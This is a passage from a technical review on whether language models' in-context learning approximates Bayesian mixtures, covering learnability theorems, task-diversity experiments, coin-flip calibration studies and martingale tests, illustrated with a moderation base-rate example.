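In-context examples could work in the same way. Text for pretraining contains many tasks, such as translating, summarising and labelling posts, and the examples in a prompt are evidence about which of them the user wants. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, turn this idea into a theorem with a finite number of examples. Earlier theory by Xie and colleagues had covered only the limit of infinitely many. The theorem makes these assumptions:

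- After every possible context, the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) are close to those of the pretraining distribution.
- Within each task, passages separated by a delimiter such as a line break are nearly independent. Their joint probability differs from the product of their separate probabilities by at most a factor of 1/c₁.
- Each task gives every token a probability above c₂ in every context.
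- The task in the prompt is one of the pretraining tasks, each of which has a prior weight of at least c₃.
- The KL divergence between the true task and any other is more than 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂)) nats per example.

If the passages are not exactly independent, the most likely answer must also lead the others by a minimum margin. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the prompt is less than ε times as probable under a rival task as under the true one, once the number of examples exceeds both

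16 T² ln²(1/c₂) ln(1/δ) / KL²  and  2 ln(1/ε) / (KL − 8 ln(1/(c₁c₂))),

where T is the number of tokens in an example. The second expression is the prior-odds formula with a safety margin. To identify the task, ε must be small enough to overcome the prior odds, so ln(1/ε) includes ln(1/c₃). The first expression protects against unlucky prompts. It grows with T² because a long example can push the log odds a long way in the wrong direction.

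The last assumption is very demanding. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has c₂ below 1/50,000, so two tasks must differ by more than 86 nats per example. If they differ by 100 nats and each example has 20 tokens, the first expression alone requires about 225 examples for 95% confidence. Under the simple formula, by contrast, the average log odds pass 99 to 1 after a single example, even from a prior weight of one in a million. The theorem is useful for showing that the required number of examples is finite and grows only polynomially, but its constants don't indicate how many examples to put in a prompt.

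It also cannot help with a change of base rate. Even if posts were reduced to single yes/no labels, c₂ could be at most 0.20, and the required gap would be 12.9 nats per example, about 200 times the gap between 20% and 35%. Wies and colleagues also measure success by whether the model picks the best answer. If only the rate is in question, "safe" is the best guess at both 20% and 35%, so a model could meet their standard without learning anything about the shift.

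Their result holds even when the labels in the prompt are randomly flipped, because the tasks differ enough to be told apart despite the wrong labels. They connect this with experiments in which random labels barely reduced accuracy, and conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. Someone who wants calibrated probabilities has to be more careful about labels, since the rate is estimated from them.

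### Fitting parameters

The rate in deployment may not be on any short list of candidates. A model can allow for this by using a continuous family of distributions, with one or more adjustable parameters and a prior density over their values. For a single rate, a common prior is the beta distribution, which has the same effect as imaginary earlier observations. The narrower the prior, the more data it takes to move the forecast from the training rate to the new one. A beta prior centred on 20% with a standard deviation of two percentage points counts as 399 observations. If the true rate is 35%, the average forecast is halfway there after 399 real posts and within one point after about 5,600. With a standard deviation of ten points, the prior counts as only 15 observations, and the average forecast is within one point after 210 posts.

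Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove a general result of this kind for an ideal Bayesian predictor. If π is the prior density at the true task, then after T examples the predictor's expected error in identifying that task is at most a multiple of ln(1/π)/T, plus a term of order (ln T)/T. They measure error by the Rényi divergence, which is related to the KL divergence, and at order ½ the multiple is three. The examples can depend on one another, and the bound applies to what the predictor knows after the last example, which is what matters to someone using a prompt. Where the prior density is zero, the error may not fall to zero as examples accumulate.

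The shape of the prior matters most for unusual tasks. For a task ten standard deviations from the centre, ln(1/π) is about 51 nats under a normal distribution but about 10 under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, because the t density falls off more slowly. Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on linear regression tasks drawn from normal and heavy-tailed priors. The normal prior gave lower errors on tasks near the centre. The heavy-tailed priors did better under large shifts, but lost this advantage when there were few pretraining tasks.

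Clarke and Barron (1990) calculated the total extra log loss from having to learn parameters from independent observations. With d parameters and n observations, it is (d/2) ln n nats plus terms that stay bounded as n grows. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, extend the upper bound to data that are dependent or change over time, as long as the family is smooth enough. They explain the formula by treating all parameter values within about 1/√n of the truth as one candidate, because n observations cannot tell them apart. These values fill a region with a volume of about n^(−d/2), and their prior weight is about that volume times w, the prior density at the truth. The usual ln(1/weight) bound then gives (d/2) ln n + ln(1/w).

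For a single rate of 35% and a uniform prior, the more exact formula that Hutter quotes from Clarke and Barron gives about 2.8 nats over 1,000 posts and 6.2 over a million. Each is less than half the corresponding ceiling from the simpler argument in the previous section (6.9 and 13.8).

Since the total grows like (d/2) ln n, the error on the next prediction should shrink like d/(2n). Van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025), in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, cite results that confirm this for independent observations with K possible outcomes, where d = K − 1. The lowest achievable worst-case expected KL divergence is (K − 1)/(2n) for large n, and a uniform prior comes within a factor of two of this.

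Higher confidence requires more data. For squared total variation, a distance based on absolute differences in probability, the optimal error at confidence 1 − δ is of order (K + ln(1/δ))/n. For KL divergence, the ln(1/δ) term is multiplied by ln K because some outcomes are so rare that the sample may miss them. Raw frequencies would assign those outcomes zero probability and risk an infinite log loss.

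Choosing among a million equally weighted known tasks adds at most 13.8 nats of total error, however long the deployment. Fitting 1,000 parameters for a new task adds about 4,600 nats over the first 10,000 observations, based on the leading term (d/2) ln n. The expected error on the next prediction is then still 1,000 / 20,000 = 0.05 nats, nearly as bad as predicting 20% when the true probability is 35%. Reducing it to 0.001 nats takes about 500,000 observations, compared with 500 for a single parameter. And 1,000 parameters is small for a sequence model. Even a 32-state Markov chain, which predicts the next state from the current one alone, has 992. Vituri and Feder (2026) report in *Misspecified Universal Learning* that the model class largely determines this added error even when the truth lies outside the class.

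When there is only one parameter to learn, though, starting from scratch can give a smaller error than starting with a correct hypothesis that pretraining made very improbable. Suppose the true rate is 35%, and a mixture gives that rate a prior weight of one in a million and puts the rest on 20%. After 227 posts, the odds between the two rates are typically about even, so the mixture forecasts 27.5%, with an error of 0.013 nats. A predictor that starts with a uniform prior over all rates has an expected error of about 0.002 nats after the same number of posts.

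*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) compares trained transformers with two ideal predictors, either of which a pretrained network might resemble. The "memorizing" predictor has a prior that covers only the tasks in the training mixture, so it only has to pick one of them. The "generalizing" predictor has a prior that covers the whole distribution those tasks came from, so it has to estimate parameters but can handle tasks that were not in training.

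### Rivals that the data so far cannot separate

In the earlier example of a rate that changes after a million posts, the data from before the change could not separate the two candidates. In such cases, the prior alone determines which candidate the mixture follows.

The kind of data a user collects can determine whether two candidates can be told apart. In the moderation example, only labelled posts can distinguish label shift from covariate shift. If label shift has raised the unsafe rate to 35%, each labelled post provides about 0.045 nats of evidence for label shift, so about 103 labelled posts move even odds to 99 to 1.

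*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that a single training procedure can produce many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain but behave very differently in deployment. It gives examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrate the effect in a small language model. They trained a transformer on strings consisting of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, then gave it prompts that break the order, with an a after a b. Its completions still had equal numbers of each letter in 43.7% of cases. Two more models, trained with additional helpful or misleading examples of such prompts, reached the same minimal test loss but had very different success rates.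 Test loss did not reflect this difference because such prompts have probability zero in the test data. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to the network's inductive biases, its built-in tendency towards some solutions over others, which act as a prior here.

The problem does not require a probability of exactly zero. The same paper proves that, in the setting Xie and colleagues studied, a distribution can be arbitrarily close to the pretraining distribution in KL divergence and still give the wrong answer to long few-shot prompts. KL divergence weights text by its probability, and these prompts are so improbable that mistakes on them hardly affect it. The theorem of Wies and colleagues is therefore less useful in practice, because its first assumption requires accurate probabilities after every context, which a low pretraining loss cannot guarantee.

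Rarity similarly increases the amount of deployment data needed. Suppose two candidate distributions differ only on posts containing a new slang term, where the probability that a post is unsafe is 20% under one and 35% under the other. If 35% is right and the term appears in one post in a thousand, the average post provides only 0.00006 nats of evidence. Moving from even odds to 99 to 1 then takes about 75,000 randomly chosen labelled posts, of which only about 75 contain the term. A team that suspects the term matters can search for posts containing it and label about 75 of those instead.

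## Whether pretrained networks behave like Bayesian mixtures

The bounds so far apply to a predictor that holds a list of candidate distributions and reweights them by Bayes' rule. A neural network is instead trained by adjusting its parameters to reduce log loss on the next observation, with no explicit prior or list of candidates. But when the training data come from many sources, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the Bayesian mixture of those sources, so a well-trained network should end up close to that mixture.

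### Why minimising log loss leads to a mixture

Suppose a network trains on one sequence of post labels from each of 1,000 platforms. On 900 platforms 20% of posts are unsafe, and on the other 100, 35% are. Nothing in a sequence identifies its platform. On average, 180 + 35 = 215 sequences start with an unsafe post, and in 36 + 12.25 = 48.25 of these the second post is also unsafe. That is 22.4%, so a forecast of 22.4% after one unsafe post has the lowest log loss. Bayes' rule gave the same figure earlier for a mixture with prior weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The network can learn this forecast just by matching frequencies in its training data.

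Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, state the general result. If B is the mixture's predictive distribution and Q is any other predictor's, then on average over the training sources

expected log loss of Q = expected log loss of B + expected KL divergence of Q from B.

The divergence is zero only when Q and B agree, so the mixture is the unique minimiser. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) describes a method that deliberately uses this result. It draws many artificial datasets from a chosen prior and trains a transformer to predict a held-out example from each. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe such training as turning a hard inference problem into a regression problem. The heavy computation happens once, during training, and the finished network adapts to new data without changing its parameters.

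*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions for a pretrained network to behave like a Bayesian mixture. Some setting of the network's parameters must reproduce the mixture's predictions, and training must find that setting. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) addresses only the first condition. It proves that if a transformer's internal states have a certain geometry, two further layers are enough to approximate the mixture over its training tasks.

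Reizinger and colleagues showed that a low training loss does not guarantee accurate predictions in contexts that are rare in training. After distribution shift, deployment data may consist largely of such contexts.

On data like the training data, the match can be very close. Feder and Urbanke trained one small transformer on flips of coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with any bias. When both were tested on 256 flips of 20% and 80% coins, the first transformer's loss was 2.293 bits lower (a bit is 0.69 nats). The difference between the two exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits, so the narrower prior helped the transformers almost exactly as much as it helped the exact predictors. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar match on a statistical estimation problem, where the transformer differed from the exact Bayesian estimator by much less than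 that estimator's own error.

A source with hidden structure was harder. Each of its 16 symbols stood for a pair of values, and the mapping from symbols to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the exact mixture had an error of 0.038 bits per symbol. Two-layer transformers had errors of 0.143 and 0.134 bits, slightly worse than the 0.124 of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040. Feder and Urbanke increased size and training together, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

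### In-context learning as inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) introduced this account for language models. In its theoretical setup, every document has a hidden concept, such as the format of short biographies, which go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a chain of unobserved states that produce the words. To predict the next word well, a language model has to infer the concept from the text so far, and the same ability lets it infer a task from examples in a prompt.

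Prompts, however, differ from pretraining documents. For example, a list that pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian" jumps from a nationality to a new name, which biographies rarely do. Each jump can count as evidence against the right concept. Xie and colleagues prove that if each example provides more evidence for the right concept than the jumps can provide against it, the model's top answer is still the best one with infinitely many examples. The proof assumes that the model matches the pretraining distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept is one of the pretraining concepts.

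"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" tested its theory on networks pretrained on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but in-context learning failed when the prompts used five new concepts, as a Bayesian mixture over the original five would. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, which fits the theory less well because a mixture that treats examples as independent gives the same answer in any order.

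### The Bayes gap

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate a network's departure from the mixture from the mixture's own uncertainty. For squared error,

expected error = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

The Bayes gap is the expected squared difference between the network's prediction and the mixture's. The posterior variance is the mixture's remaining uncertainty after the examples in the prompt. In the 1,000-platform example, the mixture predicts 22.4% after one unsafe post, with weights of 0.84 on the 20% rate and 0.16 on the 35% rate. The variance of the true rate around 22.4% is about 0.0031. If a network predicts 25% instead, its Bayes gap is 0.026² = 0.0007, and its expected squared error is the sum of the two, 0.0038. More examples in the prompt reduce the posterior variance, but reducing the Bayes gap takes better pretraining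 or a better architecture.

The same split works for log loss, with KL divergences in place of squares. The ln(1/w) bound limits only the mixture's part of the total error, not the gap between the network and the mixture. The largest models in Feder and Urbanke's experiments had gaps below 0.01 bits (0.007 nats) per token. A gap of 0.007 nats would add 7 nats over 1,000 predictions, about as much as making the true distribution's prior weight a thousand times smaller. If the gap persisted, the total would keep growing.

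Wakayama and Suzuki bound the gap for a simplified transformer that averages its features over all the examples in a prompt. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the expected gap is at most

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

where N is the number of pretraining prompts, p the number of examples in each, m the number of features, d the number of dimensions of an example, and α a measure of how smoothly the mixture's prediction varies, with a maximum of 1. More features allow a closer fit but take more data to learn. The 1/N term is there because all the examples in one prompt come from the same task, so longer prompts cannot fully replace more prompts. With nine dimensions, α = 1 and the best choice of m, halving the bound takes about 45 times as much pretraining data.

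In experiments with a GPT-2 architecture, a formula based on both N and the product pN explained 91% of the variation in the gap, compared with 3% for N alone and 2% for p alone. Wakayama and Suzuki treat this as support for the general pattern, not for the exact exponents. After only a few examples, their networks also approached the error of a predictor that knew the type of task.

They also bound the effect of a change in the inputs using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose suspicious and ordinary wording are one unit apart. If the share of suspicious posts rises from 20% to 50%, 30% of the probability moves one unit, so the distance is 0.30. For whole prompts, the Bayes gap can change by at most a constant times this distance. The constant is larger if small changes in a prompt can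 greatly change the network's predictions or the mixture's.

The theorem assumes that the relation between inputs and answers has the same distribution as in pretraining, so it covers covariate shift but not label shift.

### The number of training tasks

A mixture over a finite list of tasks gives every other task a prior weight of zero. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks have the same limitation. Each task was a set of eight coefficients relating eight input numbers to a noisy output, and each prompt contained up to 16 examples from one task. They trained transformers on different numbers of tasks, keeping the number of training sequences at 128 million, then tested them on new tasks.

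They compared each network with two predictors. The memorizing predictor has a prior that covers only the training tasks. The generalizing predictor is equivalent here to ridge regression, a form of least squares that shrinks the coefficients towards zero.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks closely matched the memorizing predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Training on more sequences per task brought the networks closer to the memorizing predictor below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and closer to ridge regression above it. Moving towards ridge regression meant a higher training loss than the minimum. Above the threshold, the networks solved new tasks about as well as possible, while the exact mixture over the same training tasks still did much worse.

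One explanation is that a network cannot store 30,000 tasks precisely, so it blurs them together. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each training task in the mixture's prior with a small cloud of similar tasks, sized to give the best results on new tasks. The networks still did better than this mixture. The threshold also grew only moderately with the number of coefficients, from about 2¹⁴ tasks with 8 coefficients to 2¹⁶ with 32. For a fixed number of tasks, the mixture fell further behind as the number of coefficients grew, because the same number of tasks covers a smaller part of the possible tasks.

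This distinction hardly matters when each task is a single event rate. If a network trains on 100 platforms with rates spread randomly between 0 and 100%, a new platform's rate is typically within about half a percentage point of one of them, so even a pure mixture over those 100 rates would forecast well. If each task had eight coefficients instead, it would take vastly more training tasks to come equally close to every new one.

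### Why networks memorise or generalise

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* models a trained network as a weighted average of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. Training decides the weights, according to

log odds of memorizing = (advantage in training loss) × γN^(1−α) − (extra complexity),

where N is now the number of training steps, and γ and α are constants fitted to the networks. The memorizing predictor has the lower training loss but is more complex, because it has to store every task. Early in training the complexity term dominates, and the network generalizes. With longer training the advantage in loss can outweigh it, and the network may lose its ability to handle new tasks. More training tasks delay this switch more than proportionally.

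The formula has three adjustable constants, including one in the complexity term. It predicts the networks' outputs well, with an average R² of 0.97 for linear regression and a rank correlation of 0.97 for estimating the proportions of different balls in an urn. Wider networks memorized more, which agrees with Raventós and colleagues' finding that adding capacity to a small network raised its threshold, while weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, lowered it.

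The two papers report different results for many tasks and very long training. Raventós and colleagues found that networks were still moving towards ridge regression after two million steps. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports a slow drift towards memorizing in the urn experiments, even with many tasks. The experiments differ and all the training runs were finite, so these results do not settle whether generalization would last indefinitely.

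Under this model, more deployment data may not fully calibrate a network, because the weights on its two predictors depend on training and stay fixed when the data arrive. Suppose a network was trained on platforms with rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and the true rate in deployment is 35%. With enough labels, the memorizing predictor approaches 30% and the generalizing predictor approaches 35%. If each has half the weight, the forecast approaches 32.5%, and more labels will not correct it. This prediction is an extrapolation, since the paper fitted the formula only to sequences from training tasks.

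### Tasks and noise levels outside the training range

Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same normal distribution as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) left a region of tasks out of training. Each task is a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the training tasks all lie within a certain angle of a fixed axis, so an angle of 180 degrees covers every direction. The exact Bayesian predictor can never converge on a direction outside the training region, because its prior is zero there.

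When the training tasks covered only directions within about 120 degrees of the axis, networks did well only in or near that region. When the tasks extended beyond that angle, networks did about equally well in every direction, including directions at least 55 degrees from the nearest training task. With noisy data, the threshold was about 135 degrees.

These angles make the extrapolation seem larger than it is. Most directions in ten dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any given axis, so about 94% of all directions lie within 120 degrees of it, and more than 99% lie within 135 degrees. Networks trained only within 45 degrees, on less than 1% of directions, had some success outside that region, which may be the more surprising result.

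*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result: a simplified transformer can solve new tasks that are linear combinations of its training tasks, even if training never included anything like them, but it fails on tasks outside that span. For example, if some training tasks depend on features A and B and others on A and C, the network can handle a task that depends on all three, but not one that depends on a new feature D. This result does not explain the 120-degree threshold, since even a narrow region around an axis contains directions whose linear combinations cover the whole space.

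Networks can also do worse than the Bayesian predictor after a shift. In *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict both an outcome and the expected size of the error. The typical noise level in training was about 1, and on similar data the transformers' loss nearly matched that of the exact Bayesian predictor. Liu and colleagues then changed the typical noise level to about 0.5, 2 or 4.

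The Bayesian predictor started with the wrong prior, but its estimates improved as examples accumulated. The transformers' estimates deviated from the Bayesian predictor's, especially after large shifts, though less with 65,536 training tasks than with 4,096. A wrong noise estimate makes a predictive distribution too narrow or too wide, even if the distribution is centred on the right value. A network that is well calibrated on data like its training data therefore may not recalibrate from new examples as a Bayesian mixture would.

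Performance can also drop when prompts are longer than those used in training. Liu and colleagues trained some transformers on prompts of up to 44 examples and tested them on up to 100. Performance dropped sharply beyond 44 examples when the transformers used the standard signal that marks each example's position, but stayed close to the Bayesian predictor's without it. A user who keeps adding deployment data to a prompt could therefore add more than the network can use well.

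### The effective model class

A network's effective model class, the set of distributions it can learn from deployment data, therefore differs from the list of its training sources. It can include tasks that never appeared in training, as in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, and exclude distributions to which the exact mixture assigns positive probability, as with the shifted noise levels. The number of training tasks, training length and network size all affect which of these happens.

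When training always draws new sources from a well-defined family, the network can also inherit the limits of that family. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on 64 symbols that stood for pairs of values, with the two values changing independently, and then scrambled the symbols. After 1,024 symbols, a transformer still had an error of 2.309 bits per symbol, close to the Bayesian predictor's 2.299. In theory, the Bayesian predictor's error levels off at 2.237 however long the sequence gets. It is unclear whether the transformer would eventually get below this limit, because 1,024 symbols are too few even for a predictor suited to the scrambled data, which would have to learn 4,032 free transition probabilities.

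In another test, the source changed after 256 symbols with no marker. At symbol 1,024, the transformer's error was still 0.350 bits higher than it would have been without the change, close to the 0.345 bits expected from the Bayesian predictor. Both were still using the old data as if nothing had changed, so a user who knows when a shift happened may get better predictions by leaving earlier observations out of the prompt.

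Feder and Urbanke expect the match with a Bayesian mixture to break down when the pretraining data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources. Raventós and colleagues also note that it is unclear how to divide a large text collection into tasks and count them. A language model's training data therefore do not provide a value of w for the ln(1/w) bound.

A developer can get some idea of this by simulation, generating many label sequences with a 35% rate, feeding them to the network, and tracking how far its average total log loss exceeds that of a forecaster who always says 35%. For a mixture that gives the 35% rate a prior weight of w, this average excess is at most ln(1/w). If the network's excess reaches 13.8 nats, the network is doing no better than a mixture with a prior weight of one in a million on that rate. If the excess keeps growing by a steady amount per post, that amount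 is the error per post that further examples are not removing.

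## How many examples in the prompt language models need

In experiments on language models, a few examples in the prompt correct much of the error in the starting forecast, but forecasts are often still off after 100 examples. Most of these experiments used open models from 2024 or earlier because researchers needed direct access to the models' probabilities. Newer models may behave differently.

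### Coin flips

Coin flips are a convenient test because the exact Bayesian forecast is easy to calculate. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and measured the probabilities of "heads" and "tails", rescaled to sum to one. The models were small, including Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters), Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B.

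Every model favoured heads when the prompt contained no flips, and stating the coin's bias in words barely helped. Models without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80% whatever bias the prompt stated. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated bias was 0% or 100%. Model size made little difference in the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

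Examples worked better than descriptions. As few as three coin flips in the prompt brought the forecasts much closer to the true rate. More flips helped further, but some error remained even after 100. The largest Pythia model generally used the flips less effectively than the smaller ones.

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the error to bad priors, but a bad prior can't easily explain the error that remains after 100 flips. Suppose a model starts by predicting 70% heads, the true rate is 20%, and three flips move the forecast halfway to the true rate on average. The prior then has the same weight as three flips, so after 100 flips it should leave an error of only about 1.5 percentage points.

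Gupta and colleagues' own analysis suggests another cause: the models discount older flips. Exact updating with a beta prior counts heads and tails, including the prior's imaginary flips, and uses the share of heads as the forecast probability of heads. Gupta and colleagues fitted a version that multiplies both counts by a discount γ before adding each new flip, so γ = 1 is exact updating. The best fits ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. They report that instruction tuning generally lowers γ, but of the three pairs they list, it fell for Llama (from 0.88 to 0.47) and Gemma (from 0.49 to 0.31) and rose for Mistral (from 0.69 to 0.91).

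A constant discount limits how much a model can learn from a long prompt. With γ = 0.88, the weight of a flip halves about every 5.5 flips. However long the prompt is, the forecast is no more precise than the average of about 16 equally weighted flips, which is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). If the true rate is 35%, the forecast's standard error is then 12 percentage points. The equivalent number of flips is about 21 for γ = 0.91 and only 2 for γ = 0.31.

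These figures may be too pessimistic for a source that doesn't change. Gupta and colleagues fitted γ to prompts in which the coin changed from 75% heads to 25% after 50 flips, and discounting old evidence makes sense after such a change.

### Larger models that overshoot

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, ran a similar test on seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models saw 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation, from coins that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. For each forecast, the models predicted the next flip by choosing between two lettered options. The researchers used the probabilities the models gave the two letters as the forecast, and swapped the letters to cancel any preference for one of them.

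The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, and larger models separated the three coins more clearly. But small models' forecasts often stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' forecasts often moved too far towards 0 or 100%. Small models also gave visibly different forecasts when they received all the flips in a single prompt.

Overshooting can be worse than not learning. If 35% of posts are unsafe, a forecast of 10% has an extra log loss of 0.227 nats per post, almost four times the extra loss of a model that stays at 20%. Samanta and colleagues link the problem to earlier findings that training after pretraining can make models overconfident.

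In a second task, the prompt contained 50 film ratings from an unknown user, and the models had to infer which of four types the user belonged to and predict the user's rating of another film. The table shows how far their answers were from the exact Bayesian answer, measured by total variation distance, the percentage of probability that would have to move between outcomes to make the two distributions match.

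| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the next rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

Larger models were better at inferring the type of user, but their rating predictions were less well calibrated. Some distance between the models' predictions and the Bayesian reference is expected, because the models were given only each type's average ratings while the reference used the full distributions. However, this was true for every model, so it does not by itself explain why the distance grew with size. Naming the inferred type in the prompt reduced the average error of the predicted ratings for some models.

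Results were similar on a medical task in which models sorted case descriptions into four levels of urgency. Larger models were better at recognising emergencies, but the seven models still put 54 to 95% of "urgent" cases in the "emergency" category. A user who needs probabilities therefore has to check them against outcomes, even when there is evidence that the model has recognised the situation.

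### Predicting the learning curve

If a model does update like a Bayesian mixture, its results with a few examples should predict its results with many. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for this. In its simplest form, there is one right task and one alternative, and after n examples the expected probability of the next correct answer is

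[ρ₊(P₊)^(Kn+1) + ρ₋(P₋)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊(P₊)^(Kn) + ρ₋(P₋)^(Kn)].

Here ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the prior weights of the right task and the alternative, and P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities each gives to a correct answer. The efficiency term K is the number of Bayesian updates that one example counts as. It allows for examples that contain many tokens or little information.

Suppose the right task has a prior weight of 1%, P₊ is 0.8, P₋ is 0.2 and K is 1. The probability of a correct answer is then 21% with no examples, 44% after three and 75% after five. If K is 0.5, reaching the same probabilities takes twice as many examples. Lowering the prior weight has less effect, since a drop from 1% to one in a million moves the halfway point from about three examples to ten. As in the earlier formula for telling candidates apart, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the prior odds against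 the right task.

Arora and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style networks on the kind of artificial text Xie and colleagues had used, then tested the formula on them. They fitted it to the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest. The typical error was 0.049 of the average probability, compared with 0.062 for a power law, in which the remaining shortfall shrinks as a fixed power of n. When they fitted the whole curve, the two formulas did about equally well.

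On seven real models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian formula had no clear advantage. Its average fitting error was 0.163, compared with 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve. Arora and colleagues therefore do not claim that language models are Bayesian. They also left out the last 10% of each model's context window (the longest prompt it can process), because many of the models got worse near its end.

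The formula describes how quickly a model settles on a task, not how accurate its probabilities are afterward. It treats all the examples as identical, but a prompt from a platform with a 35% rate contains both safe and unsafe posts. The curve also levels off at P₊ whether or not that probability is correct.

The real curve may also flatten sooner than a constant K implies. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) prompted models with up to 128 yes/no questions whose answers matched a particular personality. As the number of examples n grew, the probability of a matching answer rose slowly, then quickly, then leveled off. They fit this curve well by assuming that evidence grows in proportion to n^(1−α), with α above zero, so each new example adds less than the one before. If α were 0.5, doubling the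 prior log odds against the right task would require four times as many examples, compared with twice as many under exact updating.

Their full model also covered experiments that directly altered the language models' internal activations, and its predictions correlated with held-out results at 0.98. The researchers tested three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on behaviours they had chosen because the models could learn them within 128 examples.

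### The martingale test

A good fit to a learning curve is indirect evidence. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the martingale property, which exact Bayesian prediction must have when the order of the observations carries no information. Under this property, if a predictor generates imaginary observations from its own forecasts and then conditions on them, its forecast should stay the same on average.

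The earlier two-candidate mixture, with weights of 0.9 on a 20% rate and 0.1 on a 35% rate, forecasts a 21.5% chance that the first post is unsafe. If we sample that post from the forecast, the next forecast is 22.4% after an unsafe post and 21.2% after a safe one. The average next forecast is 0.215 × 22.4% + 0.785 × 21.2% = 21.5%, the same as the first. It should not change, because posts sampled from the mixture's own forecast add no information about the true rate.

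Falck and colleagues illustrate the risk with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. The company uses a language model to generate results for the other 50, repeats this many times, and decides whether to continue based on the average result. If the model lacks the martingale property, that average can depend on how many patients the model generates or on their order.

The tests covered Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4, all of which are now old. After 50 yes/no observations, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures became more frequent when they generated 100 more. With normally distributed numbers, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on short continuations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a simple medical task written in words.

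Falck and colleagues also checked how uncertain the models were about the underlying rate, which they estimated from the spread between many generated continuations. For a Bayesian predictor, this spread shrinks roughly as 1/√n. It shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had few observations. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian pattern.

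Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their conclusion is convincing for exact updating, but the martingale property is a poor guide to calibration, because a forecaster who always predicts 20% satisfies it even if 20% is wrong. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), a follow-up that calculates the test from a model's exact answer probabilities instead of samples, also treats coherence and calibration as separate questions.

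### What the inconsistency costs

A predictor can also fail the test and still have a low log loss. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, argue that the useful question is how much log loss the inconsistency adds. They focus on the order of the examples, which changes a language model's forecast but not a Bayesian one when order carries no information. If B is the Bayesian forecast, they show that

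average KL divergence from B over orders = KL divergence of the averaged forecast from B + cost of using a single order,

where the last term is never negative. Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 35%, and a model says 25% with the examples in one order and 45% in another. The average KL divergence is 0.023 nats. The averaged forecast is exactly 35%, so in this case the whole error comes from using a single order.

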